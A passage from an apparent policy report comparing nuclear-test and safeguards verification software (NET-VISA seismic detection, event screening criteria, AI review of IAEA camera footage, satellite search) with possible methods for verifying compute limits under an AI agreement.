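This affects any error rate that uses the reviewed bulletin as its standard, because a real event that the software finds and an analyst confirms can still be counted as false. In March 2009, for example, a newer program found a small Central Asian earthquake from signals at three stations, and a regional network confirmed it. Only one of the three was a primary station, so the event could not have entered the reviewed bulletin without further signals. Similarly, a compute verifier that reported only training runs above a legal limit would understate its detectors' accuracy unless it kept a record of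 the smaller runs it had correctly identified.

### NET-VISA

The newer program, NET-VISA (Network Processing Vertically Integrated Seismic Analysis), grew out of a 2009 workshop at which the CTBTO asked machine-learning researchers how to improve its processing. NET-VISA takes the same arrivals as Global Association and also combines them into events, but it uses an explicit model of probabilities.

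The model describes how events produce signals. One part gives the rate at which events occur, about 4.6 an hour in the original version, and how likely they are at each place and magnitude. Another gives the chance that a particular station detects an event of a given size, depth and distance, and how far the measured time and direction usually stray from the prediction. A third describes the false arrivals and coda at each station. Bayes' rule then gives

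*P*(events | signals) ∝ *P*(events) × *P*(signals | events)

and the program searches for the set of events that makes the right-hand side as large as possible. It begins by treating each arrival as a P-wave and tracing it back to a possible source. Then it repeatedly adjusts the locations and reassigns the signals, and finally deletes events that the evidence does not support.

The decision to keep or delete an event depends on its score. This is the probability of the signals if the event happened, multiplied by the event's own prior probability, and divided by the probability that the same signals were only noise or coda. For a single wave type it can be written as

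score = *P*(event) × ∏ (*d* × *m* / *n*) × ∏ (1 − *d*)

The first product covers the stations that recorded a matching signal, and the second covers those that did not. For each station, *d* is the chance of detecting such an event, *m* is the probability of the measured time, direction and strength if the event caused the signal, and *n* is the probability of getting that signal from noise or coda. The program deletes events that score below 1. Silent stations also count as evidence, which older methods usually ignore. If a station would detect 90% of such events and recorded nothing, the score falls to a tenth.

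Arora and colleagues give an example from March 2009, when a small earthquake occurred north of New Zealand. They use logarithms of the scores, so an event needs more than 0 to survive. Analysts located the earthquake from signals at two Australian stations and one in New Zealand, and their version scores 13.3 under NET-VISA's model. Global Association had combined signals from the Australian stations with one from Argentina and put the event several hundred kilometres too far west. That version scores −1.8, because the Argentine signal fitted poorly and few earthquakes had ever occurred at the supposed location, so NET-VISA would have deleted it.

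NET-VISA learns most of its probabilities from the analysts' decisions. In the version that the IDC put into use in 2018, a program recalculated them every week from the latest 60 days of the LEB. The IDC had tried several training periods and chosen the one with the lowest weighted total of errors, counting a false event as a tenth of a missed one. With that weighting, it is worth showing analysts any candidate with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being real, because at 1 in 11 there are ten false candidates for each real one, and together they count the same as one missed event. A system tuned this way will produce many false alerts even when it works as intended.

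If analysts regularly overlook some kind of event, a model that learns from their decisions will learn to treat its signals as noise. Comparisons with sources outside the IDC are therefore important. In one test, Arora and colleagues used a catalogue of 132 earthquakes in the continental United States from a much denser network. NET-VISA found 14% of them, while the IDC's analysts had found 3%. Both shares are low because most of the earthquakes were very small, but the difference shows that the program had not just copied the analysts' omissions.

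### How NET-VISA performed in tests

In the original test, on one week of data from 2009, NET-VISA found 88.5% of the 832 events in the LEB, compared with 69.7% for Global Association. It missed about 60% fewer events without reporting more false ones. Its advantage was greatest for events with little evidence. Global Association found 49% and NET-VISA 77% of the events whose detecting stations all lay in roughly the same direction, while both programs found every event that was surrounded by stations.

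The IDC then made its own comparisons, using the reviewed bulletin as the standard:

| Period | Reviewed events found: Global Association | Reviewed events found: NET-VISA | Automatic events unconfirmed: Global Association | Automatic events unconfirmed: NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months from June 2012 | 75.0% | 86.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| 27.5 hours after the 2011 Tohoku earthquake | 69.3% | 80.0% | 38.2% | 1.6% |
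| July 2018 to July 2019 | 69.8% | 86.4% | 55.9% | 52.5% |

The period after the Tohoku earthquake in Japan was the hardest to process because the aftershocks came so fast. NET-VISA needed a machine with 160 processor cores to keep up in nearly real time. Its share of unconfirmed events in this period was very low, probably because the aftershocks were large enough for many stations to record them clearly.

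The comparison for 2018–19 is the most useful, since it covers more than a year of normal operations. For every 100 events in the reviewed bulletin, its percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| Per 100 reviewed events | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Events found | 70 | 86 |
| Events missed | 30 | 14 |
| Unconfirmed events | 88 | 96 |
| Cost, with a missed event priced at 10 and an unconfirmed one at 1 | 391 | 232 |

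NET-VISA's list was longer, so analysts had about 7 more unconfirmed events to reject, even though the unconfirmed share was lower. But NET-VISA missed about 17 fewer events. It would still be better if a missed event counted only half as much as a false one, so the improvement does not depend on the relative weight the IDC chose for the two errors.

Some of the unconfirmed events were real. In an earlier trial, two analysts went back over three days the IDC had already reviewed and examined 116 events that only NET-VISA had found. They accepted 42 (36%), but only 6 met the criteria for the reviewed bulletin. Most of the real events that people had missed were therefore too small or too poorly recorded for the IDC to report.

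### Explosions where earthquakes are rare

A program that has learned where earthquakes usually happen might miss an explosion in a region without earthquakes. Specialists raised this concern while the IDC was evaluating NET-VISA. The concern is serious because a state could choose such a region for a secret test.

The original model allows for events in places with little or no past seismic activity. Past earthquakes determine 99.9% of the location probability, and the remaining 0.1% is spread evenly over the whole Earth, so no place has a probability of zero. Compared with a model that treats all places alike, the penalty for a quiet location can lower an event's probability by at most a factor of 1,000, or 6.9 points on the logarithmic scale. In the New Zealand example, the clear signal from each Australian station added 13 to 15 points, about twice the maximum penalty.

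NET-VISA gave North Korea's third nuclear test, in February 2013, a score of 821.5, of which the location contributed −12.7. The least likely location of any event in that year's data contributed −23.8 to that event's score. If the same explosion had taken place there, its score would still have been about 810.

A test that strong was never at risk of being missed. Global Association, which has no map of past earthquakes, also detected every North Korean test from 2006 onwards. A faint explosion that only two or three stations pick up is harder to detect. The New Zealand earthquake was about that faint, and it would still have scored about 7 at the unlikely location that Global Association chose for it. But an event with slightly worse signals could pass in an earthquake zone and fail in a quiet region. For such events, the map of past earthquakes reduces the chance of detection, and analysts'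 scanning is the remaining safeguard.

A model trained on past violations at computing sites would have the same difficulty, with far fewer examples to learn from. Its designers could copy the IDC's remedy by reserving some probability for violations at places and times where none has occurred before.

### Introducing NET-VISA alongside the old program

The IDC introduced NET-VISA gradually, running it alongside Global Association from July 2017. At first it used data from the primary seismic stations only, and two analysts tried out the results. In January 2018 all analysts began to use it. They reviewed the normal automatic list first, then pressed a button to see NET-VISA's additional candidates. In June 2018 the IDC gave NET-VISA the same seismic, underwater and infrasound data as Global Association.

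With this arrangement, a fault in NET-VISA could not damage the normal list, and every decision on an extra candidate tested the new program. Analysts confirmed about 7 more events a day, an increase of 4.6%. But they still had to start from Global Association's events. NET-VISA usually connects more signals to each event, so starting from its list should leave analysts less to correct.

In 2021 the IDC tested NET-VISA in place of the old program through the whole chain of three lists. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos report that it performed better, but some of its events broke the event definition criteria. Applying the criteria lowered its performance by 5%. *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2023 the tests used a configuration that matched the operational system, and that analysts judged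 the results.

The weekly relearning was another obstacle because experts feared that an error during training could interrupt operations. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025), in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, therefore calculated the probabilities once from about ten years of data. In a test on eight weeks of events, the share of LEB events found rose from 77.0% to 78.0%. A combined measure of errors, which weights missed events about ten times as heavily as false ones, improved from 0.233 to 0.228. These gains are small, and the main benefit is stability. Long averages will adapt more slowly when a station's behaviour changes, which could matter because CTBTO worked on 62 equipment renewal projects across the network in 2025.

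In 2025 Working Group B, the committee through which member states supervise the verification system, approved NET-VISA with these long-term probabilities as the new starting point for analysts' review. It also agreed that authorised users in the member states should receive the resulting list. CTBTO describes this as an approved plan to swap the two programs and does not report that the swap had happened by the end of the year. The approval came sixteen years after the workshop. A new AI agreement could hardly wait that long for its software, but it could follow the same steps: run the new program alongside the old one, use it to suggest extra candidates after normal review, and replace the old program only after analysts have judged the results.

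### How much the software still misses

Scanning adds about 17 to 21% of events, according to Ali and Alamneh. Most of these events have a magnitude below 4, and most have fewer than eight of the signals that analysts use to locate an event. Analysts scan recordings by eye, but they now also use the NET-VISA button and a tool that shows when waves from a possible event should have reached each station, so part of the 17 to 21% comes from software.

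In other sources, the share of reviewed events missing from the automatic list ranges from 12% to 30%. Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that about 20% of LEB events were missing. Much of the variation comes from differences in the criteria used to match automatic events to reviewed ones.

| Source and period of data | Standard | Rule for matching events | Share missed by Global Association |
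|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier, October 2002 | Reviewed bulletin | Same identification number | 12% |
| Arora and colleagues, March 2009 | LEB | Within 5° and 50 seconds | 30% |
| IDC test, 2012 | Reviewed bulletin | At least two shared signals, within 18° and 120 seconds | 25% |
| Rambolamanana and colleagues, reported in 2023 | LEB | Same identification number | about 20% |
| IDC comparison, 2018–19 | Reviewed bulletin | At least two shared signals, within 20° and 120 seconds | 30% |

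An event keeps its identification number when an analyst edits it. If the software places an earthquake far from its true position, and the analyst moves it and replaces most of its signals, the event still counts as found. A rule based on shared signals or distance may count it as missed. If the analyst instead deletes the automatic event and builds a new one from the same signals, the new event has a different number and counts as missed. This happened with 71 events in October 2002.

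The choice of standard also affects the results, because the LEB includes small events that the reviewed bulletin leaves out, and the software is more likely to miss those. The network has also grown since 2002. For both reasons, the rise from 12% to 20% between the two studies that used identification numbers is not evidence that the software got worse.

Comparisons between two programs are more reliable when the standard, the matching rule and the period are the same for both, as they were in 2018–19. States negotiating a compute agreement would need to settle all three before writing a required error rate into it. Otherwise a supplier could meet or fail a limit of 20% missed events just by changing the matching rule.

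## Screening out earthquakes without screening out explosions

The reviewed bulletin lists about 100 events a day, nearly all of them earthquakes or other harmless disturbances. As soon as the IDC releases this bulletin, a program checks each event against a few fixed criteria and produces a second list, the screened bulletin, which leaves out events that look natural so that possible explosions stand out. No analyst checks these decisions. If the program mistook a nuclear explosion for an earthquake, the screened bulletin would leave it out.

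### Why the IDC does not name nuclear tests

Under the treaty's Protocol (reprinted in CTBTO, 2023), the IDC screens out events "consistent with natural phenomena or non-nuclear, man-made phenomena" and leaves member states to judge the rest.

This division has a technical reason and a political one. Seismic waves can show that an event was too deep to be an explosion, but not that an explosion was nuclear, because a large chemical blast produces similar waves. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012) explain in *CTBTO* that the unequivocal evidence comes from radioactive particles and gases, which other stations in the network collect from the air. The political reason is that if the organization in Vienna labelled an event a "nuclear test", it would in effect be accusing a state.

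The Protocol also requires the IDC to publish numbers showing how far each event meets the criteria. A state that distrusts the shared criteria can give the IDC its own, which the IDC must apply automatically and free of charge. The results count as that state's product, so the state can use stricter criteria without persuading others to adopt them.

### The three criteria in use

The depth criterion relies on the limits of drilling. Nuclear tests have reached depths of about 3 km, according to *Constraining shallow seismic event depth via synthetic modeling for Expert Technical Analysis*, while earthquakes can occur hundreds of kilometres down. Fisk, Conrad and Jepsen, in *Development of Improved Capabilities for Depth Determination*, give the rule as it stood in 2001. The program screens out an event if

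*D* − (2*s* + *k*) > 10 km

where *D* is the estimated depth, *s* is its standard error and *k* is an extra margin for errors in the model of the Earth's interior. The margin is normally 20 km, so an event with a standard error of 5 km must appear to be more than 40 km deep. The IDC still calculates a depth score, though it may have changed these constants since.

The extra margin drops to zero if at least three stations recorded a clear echo, and if the echo's delay behind the direct wave is long enough and grows with distance from the event as theory predicts. The echo is the part of the wave that travels up from a deep event and bounces off the surface. Its delay shows how deep the event was.

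Fisk and colleagues applied the rule to 5,412 events from late 1999. It screened out 1,079 of them (20%), and only 128 met the conditions for echoes. They also compared the IDC's ordinary depth estimates with an American catalogue for 1,086 events. The rule had not screened out any event that the American catalogue placed shallower than 10 km. The echoes were less reliable, because analysts had misidentified some of them and several events with invalid echoes still met the conditions. An analyst's error can therefore remove the safety margin just before the program applies the rule.

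The second criterion compares two measures of an event's size. Body-wave magnitude, *mb*, comes from waves that travel through the Earth's interior, and surface-wave magnitude, *Ms*, from waves that travel along its surface. For the same *mb*, an earthquake usually has a larger *Ms* than an explosion. Coyne and colleagues call this the IDC's most effective criterion. The test uses the quantity *A* × *mb* − *Ms*, which IDC's *Formats and Protocols for Messages* (2000) lists together with its confidence interval. An event looks like an earthquake if

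*A* × *mb* − *Ms* + margin of error < *c*

where *A* and *c* are constants chosen from past explosions and earthquakes. The choice matters for North Korea's 2009 test, which had an *mb* of 4.5 and an *Ms* of 3.6. With the older values of *A* = 1.25 and *c* = 2.20, the left side is 2.03 before adding the margin of error, so only that margin could have kept the test on the list. Seismologists later proposed *A* = 1 and *c* = 0.64. With those values the left side is 0.90, well on the explosion side.

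*Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* (2015) reports that North Korea's first three tests all had higher surface-wave magnitudes than other explosions with a similar *mb*, and that scientists still do not fully understand why the criterion works. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2021) mention reports that the criterion failed to identify some of the North Korean explosions. An explosion at a new site, in unfamiliar rock, could also behave differently from those used to set the criterion's constants.

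The third criterion applies to events at sea. An explosion in water produces very strong sound, and its gas bubble expands and collapses several times, creating regular pulses. An earthquake under the seabed produces sound without these pulses. The IDC's message format lists the inputs to the test: the strength of the sound compared with background noise, any sign of regular pulses, whether land blocked the path to the station, and the smallest water depth in the area where the event may have happened. If a station had a clear path and recorded nothing like an explosion, the event probably took place below the seabed. It could still have been a bomb in a hole drilled under the sea floor. The test probably includes water depth because drilling secretly in deep ocean is difficult.

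### How the scores produce four categories

Each criterion gives a score, and a score above zero means the event looks natural. *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, a September 2025 CTBTO poster by Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, describes how the program sorts events and gives the percentage in each category. Since there are about 99 reviewed events a day, each percentage is also roughly the number of events in that category per day.

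| Category | Condition | Share of reviewed events, 2012–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Not considered | Magnitude (*mb*) below 3.5 | 35% |
| Insufficient data | Magnitude high enough, but no score available | 19% |
| Screened out | At least one score above zero | 32% |
| Not screened out | At least one score available, none above zero | 14% |

The screened bulletin omits only the screened-out events, so it keeps about 68% of reviewed events. In years with an exceptionally large earthquake, that share falls to between 60 and 65%.

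A single positive score is enough to clear an event, even if another criterion points strongly to an explosion. Each new criterion can therefore only increase the chance of clearing a real explosion. If each criterion wrongly cleared 2.5% of explosions and the errors were independent, three criteria together would clear 7.3% and four would clear 9.6%.

An event below magnitude 3.5 could still be a nuclear test. Saragiotis, Fernando and colleagues, in *A comparison of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletins with a baseline*, estimate that an unconcealed magnitude 3.5 explosion in hard rock has a yield of about 0.1 kilotons, less than a hundredth of the Hiroshima bomb's. A state that muffled its explosion in a large cavity could test a bigger device and stay below that magnitude. The program does not try to screen out events this small, so they all stay in the screened bulletin.

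### Larger events are easier to clear

Among events large enough for screening, the program clears a much higher share of the strong ones:

| Magnitude (*mb*) | Screened out | Insufficient data | Not screened out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 4 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| 4 to 4.5 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Above 6 | 95% | 2% | 5% |

These shares are approximate. The 17% and the 60% are what remains after subtracting the other two figures in the row.

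Weak events often lack the measurements used in screening. Their surface waves may be lost in background noise. If their depth is too uncertain, the IDC fixes it at the surface, so the depth test can't be applied. Screening therefore works least well for small explosions, which are also the easiest to hide.

CTBTO describes the remaining events as potentially suspicious, which is misleading for most of them because about four in five were too small for the test or had no score. Even the roughly 66,000 events that the program tested and did not clear from 2012 to 2024 are rarely suspicious. North Korea carried out four nuclear tests in those years, and no other state is known to have carried out any. If all four are among the 66,000, they make up about one in 16,000.

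Pearce reports in *North Korea* that the country's first nuclear explosion, on 9 October 2006, was one of ten events that day that the program tested but did not screen out, so its category did not distinguish it from the other nine. Governments were already interested in it because of where and when it happened.

### Why the ratio of P-waves to S-waves is not in use

A fourth criterion, the ratio of P-waves to S-waves measured at stations near the event, could help with small events. An explosion pushes rock outward and produces strong P-waves. In an earthquake, rock slides along a fault and produces stronger S-waves, which travel more slowly and shake the ground from side to side. In CTBTO's example, recordings from South Korea show large P-waves and small S-waves for the 2006 test, and the opposite pattern for a 2002 earthquake in the same region.

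*Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) reports that the ratio performed about as well as comparing magnitudes in studies of Soviet nuclear tests, chemical explosions and earthquakes. It also worked for much smaller events, which distant stations do not record. The IDC has insufficient data for 38% of events between magnitude 3.5 and 4, and the ratio might therefore reduce that share.

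The treaty permits regional criteria of this kind, but the member states' Working Group B decided at its 49th session to keep the ratio out of use because it could screen out an explosion. Scientists had tested the ratio mostly in regions around known test sites, and a secret test might take place elsewhere. The IDC still calculates and stores the score. If the working group reconsiders, it will have years of results to examine, and in the meantime a mistake in the score cannot remove an event from the list.

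Villagrán and colleagues describe the danger as an increased chance of "false positives", meaning events that the program wrongly recognises as natural. A verifier looking for explosions would count the same mistake as a missed event. An agreement that limited "false positives" without defining the term could therefore limit the wrong error.

### Who subscribes to the screened bulletin

Users can subscribe to the IDC's lists by email. The reviewed bulletin has 117 subscriptions, the screened bulletin has 15, and an intermediate version, which keeps every event and adds its scores and category, has 31. Villagrán and colleagues suggest that users may be less interested in the screened lists. They also note that the IDC's training courses for national data centres do not cover screening, which they consider very important for verification.

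Most subscribers do not have the screened bulletin sent to them automatically. They may still use screening, since they can download the scores or apply national criteria to the reviewed bulletin. Some subscriptions belong to individual users, so we cannot tell from the subscription numbers how many governments use each list. A plausible reason for not subscribing to the screened bulletin is that it removes only a third of the events, which saves little work, and an expert worried about a particular region will want to see everything that happened there.

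### When software may clear an event

A false positive takes some of an analyst's time, and the analyst can correct it. A wrongly cleared explosion is more dangerous because nobody is assigned to look at it again. The IDC limits this risk by using few criteria and basing them on physical differences. It also keeps cleared events in the reviewed bulletin, where any member state can examine them. Member states must approve the procedures and criteria, so no single government or supplier can quietly change what the program clears.

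Physical criteria are especially important because testing alone can hardly prove that a clearance rule is safe. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* describes how the IDC's predecessor assessed its first criteria on more than 30,000 events from 1996 and 1997. Those events were enough to measure how many earthquakes the criteria remove, but only a handful of nuclear tests took place in those years. To show with 95% confidence that a rule clears fewer than 1% of explosions, the IDC would have to try it on about 300 explosions without a mistake. Records of Cold War tests help, but the present network has recorded only six announced nuclear tests since 2006, all at the same site.

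Physical criteria are also safer to publish, because a state that knows the depth rule still cannot place a bomb 40 km underground. Comparing magnitudes offers less protection, because it relies on a pattern that scientists cannot fully explain and that the North Korean tests fit poorly.

A clearance rule for a computing cluster would likewise have to rest on something the operator cannot fake, such as the hardware's maximum speed, rather than on power use that resembles inference, which an operator might be able to imitate. A site with 1,000 chips, each limited to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, can perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, so it could not complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on its own in that time. A verifier that had counted the chips could clear the site for the quarter without knowing what it computed. The rule would also need a running total across quarters and proof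 that the site was not sharing a training run with others. A site with 100,000 chips could never qualify, since it could finish the same run in about a day at full speed.

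## Reviewing camera footage from declared nuclear sites

A count of chips or fuel assemblies may go out of date as soon as somebody moves one. At nuclear sites, cameras and seals let inspectors rely on an earlier count until their next visit. In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Software does a growing part of the work of reviewing the footage.

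### What the cameras and seals are for

"Continuity of knowledge" is inspectors' term for an unbroken record that the material they once measured is still in place. *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) describes how they maintain it at the ponds where used reactor fuel cools. Inspectors first confirm that the fuel is there by the faint light its radiation produces in the water, or by its gamma rays if old fuel glows too weakly. A camera then records the pond, and inspectors sometimes also seal the cover plates. Every three months they check that the camera is working and any seals are intact. Without this equipment, they would have to measure the whole pond again each time.

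The footage matters more once fuel leaves the pond. Operators move older fuel into casks, heavy shielded containers for dry storage. One cask can hold more than one significant quantity of plutonium. *Nu Tools* (2021), a study of possible uses for neutrino detectors, explains that neutron and gamma measurements can hardly show whether material is missing from the centre of a cask, because the surrounding fuel blocks the radiation. Opening a closed cask is risky and expensive. Inspectors therefore depend on footage of its move from the pond and on the seals they attach to it.

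Some storage facilities now use a laser curtain, which detects anything entering a protected area, so that inspectors do not have to seal each cask separately. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists five facilities in four states that had one by the end of 2024.

### How footage reaches inspectors

*Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) reported that most surveillance systems still had no real-time remote monitoring, so inspectors had to collect the recordings on their visits. The IAEA has since expanded remote transmission to its headquarters and regional offices, which saves inspectors this task and lets technicians notice early when a camera is failing. The agency reports that its surveillance systems, electronic seals and other field instruments were available more than 99.9% of the time they were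 needed. That figure covers only equipment failures, not how often reviewers overlook something in the pictures.

Euratom's inspectors review their footage in Luxembourg and compare it with what the operator has declared. A cask leaving the pond is normal if the operator reported the transfer, but an unreported transfer needs an explanation, as does a reported one that never appears on camera.

### Why motion detection raised so many false positives

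For more than two decades, inspectors at both agencies used General Advanced Review Software (GARS). *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) describes its replacement, which plays footage from several cameras in sync so that a reviewer can follow an object from one view to the next.

Inspectors usually shorten the review with motion detection. An inspector marks an area of the image, such as a doorway or the edge of a pond. The software compares successive images and raises an alert if enough of the marked area has changed. It does not identify what caused the change, so a worker walking past, a moving shadow or an empty crane can all trigger it. In a busy reactor hall these events happen every day, while cask transfers are much rarer.

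A camera that takes a picture every five minutes produces 52,560 pictures in six months. If the software wrongly flags only 1.3% of them, an inspector has nearly 700 false positives to examine. Raising the threshold would remove some of these, but the software could then miss a slow or distant movement. Marking a smaller area of the image for screening would also reduce false positives, but the software could miss a cask taken out by another route.

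### Detecting casks instead of movement

The IAEA's newer method recognises particular objects. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes neural networks trained to find casks moving from ponds to dry storage at CANDU reactors, a Canadian design. The team chose these transfers because inspectors take especially long to review them. Servers process the remotely transmitted images automatically, and the results appear as flagged events in the NGSR software. The system can also fill in a draft report with a list of predefined activities. An inspector then examines and interprets the events.

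In tests, the networks were "far superior" to motion detection in accuracy. Motion detection is easy to beat on false positives but harder to beat on missed events, because it flags almost anything that moves. A network trained on casks might overlook fuel in an unfamiliar container. Motion detection is therefore still useful where nothing should be moving, and a radiation sensor beside the camera would provide evidence that does not depend on the container's appearance.

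By June 2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning review at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan.

### A small classifier for each camera

Nuclear sites differ so much that a network trained at one may be of little use at another. Ready-made image-recognition models rarely cover the relevant equipment, and labelling thousands of pictures for every site would take too long. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) developed the Next Generation Model Trainer to solve this problem. It trains a separate model for each camera and area of interest (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer et al., 2026, *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*).

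Each model has two parts. A large vision network, already trained on other pictures, turns an image into a list of numbers describing its contents. A small classifier then uses those numbers to sort images into relevant and irrelevant. Only the classifier needs training for the new camera. In a simple classifier, training means choosing one weight for each number and a threshold for the weighted sum, which takes far fewer examples than training a whole network.

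Inspectors label the images, and two techniques reduce how many they have to label. With active learning, the software selects the images whose labels would improve the classifier most, typically those with the least certain classifications. With label propagation, it copies a label to other images that closely resemble the labelled one. Label propagation saves a lot of work on footage from a fixed camera, where thousands of images are nearly identical, but it can spread an inspector's mistake to all of them.

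Near-identical images also make testing harder. If one picture of a transfer is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the classifier will appear more accurate than it is. A fair test uses footage from a different period than the training footage.

### From 700 events to 11

In one six-month period, the new tool reduced the number of events that inspectors had to review closely from 700 to 11, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). Euratom is now introducing the tool at nuclear installations across the EU.

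The JRC adds that the tool still spots "everything that matters". If so, at least 689 of the 700 events were false positives. But in its announcement, the JRC does not report how many events were relevant, how many cameras the example covers, or how anyone checked the 689 events that are no longer flagged. The announcement is therefore better evidence that the tool reduces workload than that it misses no relevant events.

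Even a perfect result on this example would be weak evidence. If all 11 events were relevant and the tool missed none, the true rate of missed events could still be as high as 24%. Showing a rate below 1% would take 300 or so events, which would take more than 13 years to collect at 11 every six months. Inspectors could combine results from many cameras to reach that number sooner. That would test the training method, but any one camera's classifier could still be faulty because each is trained separately.

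Checking a sample of the discarded events can reveal a classifier that fails regularly, but it is a poor way to find a single miss. By the IAEA's sampling formula, an inspector who wanted a 90% chance of finding one relevant event among the 689 would have to review about 620 of them. If the tool had wrongly discarded ten, a sample of 142 would be enough to find at least one. To measure single misses, inspectors need to review some footage completely, ideally with staged transfers added, and compare their results with the tool's. The JRC says that each model is tested at length with inspectors after its initial training.

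*Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification* (Sokolov, 2021) reports that an IAEA working group identified the need to penalise missed events when training such systems. The penalty would have to be much larger than the IDC's, which counts one missed event as ten false positives. If 11 of the 700 events were relevant, motion detection would receive 689 penalty points on that scale. Software that never raised an alert would receive only 110, even though it missed every transfer. Motion detection would score better only if a missed event counted as more than about 63 false positives.

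### Searching footage with a typed description

The systems described so far need labelled examples. General vision-language models, trained on huge numbers of pictures and texts, may need few or none. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes review tools built around such models at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The models turn pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting description have similar lists. A reviewer could type "a cask on a trailer" and see the closest matches first.

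The team tried the toolkit at a training exercise where participants had recorded images similar to real safeguards footage. The software processed the images overnight, and the team presented the results on the last day. Participants liked being able to search with text. The trial showed that the approach is practical within the length of an exercise, but the participants' approval is weak evidence of how many events the toolkit would miss.

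A general model could help detect unfamiliar containers that a cask detector misses. According to the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, experts at an IAEA workshop in January 2025 recommended exploring general models for detecting unexpected movements and using simple, specialised models for well-defined tasks. An inspectorate could do both by using small classifiers for routine transfers and text searches of the footage for anything unusual. But a text search always returns a closest match, so inspectors would need a rule for how far down the results to look.

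### Who draws the conclusion

The workshop report also limits the role of AI, which "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". The limit on recommendations is stricter than a requirement for human approval, because it rules out even a recommendation that an inspector could accept or reject. The report summarises discussions with 30 outside experts and is meant to inform the agency's internal policies, so it is not binding.

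In December 2025 the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Rafael Grossi, said that AI "still needs a human to make sure it is right", as quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) announces SGAi, an initiative to find uses for AI and deploy it, with policies and procedures to ensure responsible use. SGAi is mainly meant to improve efficiency, because the IAEA's safeguards department has a growing workload and a strained budget.

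Pressure to save time can weaken human control even if the formal limit doesn't change. If inspectors look closely at only 11 of 700 events, the software has in effect screened out the other 689. Inspectors can still return to the original footage, but they have little reason to, and people tend to check less carefully when an aid is usually right. The inspectorates could treat each classifier as the CTBTO treats its screening criteria, formally approving it before use and recording everything it clears.

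### What a declared data centre has in common

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses 24 of the agency's verification tools separately for possible use on AI. For camera review, the comparison depends on whether the verifier wants to monitor the hardware or the computation:

| What makes nuclear footage easier to review | At a declared data centre |
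|---|---|
| Cameras stay in fixed positions | The same, at doors, loading bays and rows of servers |
| Operators declare transfers | Possible for deliveries, repairs and removals |
| Relevant activities recur and look alike | True of server movements, which are more frequent |
| Casks weigh many tonnes | Servers need a trolley, but one person can carry a chip |
| The inspectorate controls the footage | Possible if the operator accepts cameras |
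| The footage shows the regulated activity | True of moving hardware, but not of computing |

The last row is the most important. A server looks the same whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions, so no improvement in image recognition would reveal a forbidden training run on chips that stay in place. Inspectors could instead monitor chips as they monitor fuel in a pond, by counting them once and then using footage and seals to confirm that nobody has taken any away. Seals on network cabinets could also reveal an undeclared connection to another cluster.

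In the earlier example, an operator needed 402 of a site's 12,500 servers for a secret run elsewhere. If 5% of the servers leave for repair each year, about 12 go out each week. An operator who disguised every removal as a repair would need about eight months to remove all 402. The camera would record each departure as a normal event, so the verifier would also have to match serial numbers when servers came back. Seals on the server cases would make it harder to remove individual chips.

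Training a classifier for each camera would suit data centres well, because their layouts differ and servers move often enough to supply examples. Confidentiality would limit outside testing for both nuclear sites and data centres. Inspectorates cannot give sensitive footage to outside researchers, so the researchers cannot repeat the tests as they can with earthquake recordings. An agreement could require the verifier to publish error rates for staged removals, which would reveal little about the site.

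Cameras also depend on the host state's continued consent. Egypt Independent's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) reports that the IAEA asked for Iran to be held accountable for failing to comply with safeguards. When a camera stops recording, the verifier knows at once that its record has a gap but not whether anyone moved anything, so it needs access to the site to count again.

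## Searching satellite images for undeclared sites

Cameras and seals help only where a verifier knows that a site exists and the state lets inspectors in. Satellites can photograph an entire country without its permission, but finding an unknown site in the images is much harder than monitoring a known one.

### Watching a site and searching for one

Analysts monitor a known site by comparing images from different dates, a method called change detection. In a broad-area search, people or software examine a whole region for a certain kind of object, and nearly everything they look at is irrelevant.

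Suppose software divides a region into a million image tiles, ten of which contain a secret site. If it recognises 90% of the sites and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other tiles, it will raise about 1,009 alerts, of which 9 are real. If the same software compared monthly images of 100 known sites, it would make 1,200 comparisons and raise about one false alert a year. The error rate is the same, but the search covers far more places.

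Under a new agreement, the first search of a region should take more work than later ones. Most of the false alerts in later searches will come from the same harmless buildings, so analysts can keep a list of those they have already checked and concentrate on tiles that have changed.

### Missile sites in south-eastern China

University of Missouri researchers tested this kind of search on satellite images of 88,640 km² of south-eastern China, nearly the area of Portugal (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017, *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*). Surface-to-air missile sites suit automated detection because they typically have four to six launch pads in a ring or semicircle around a command post.

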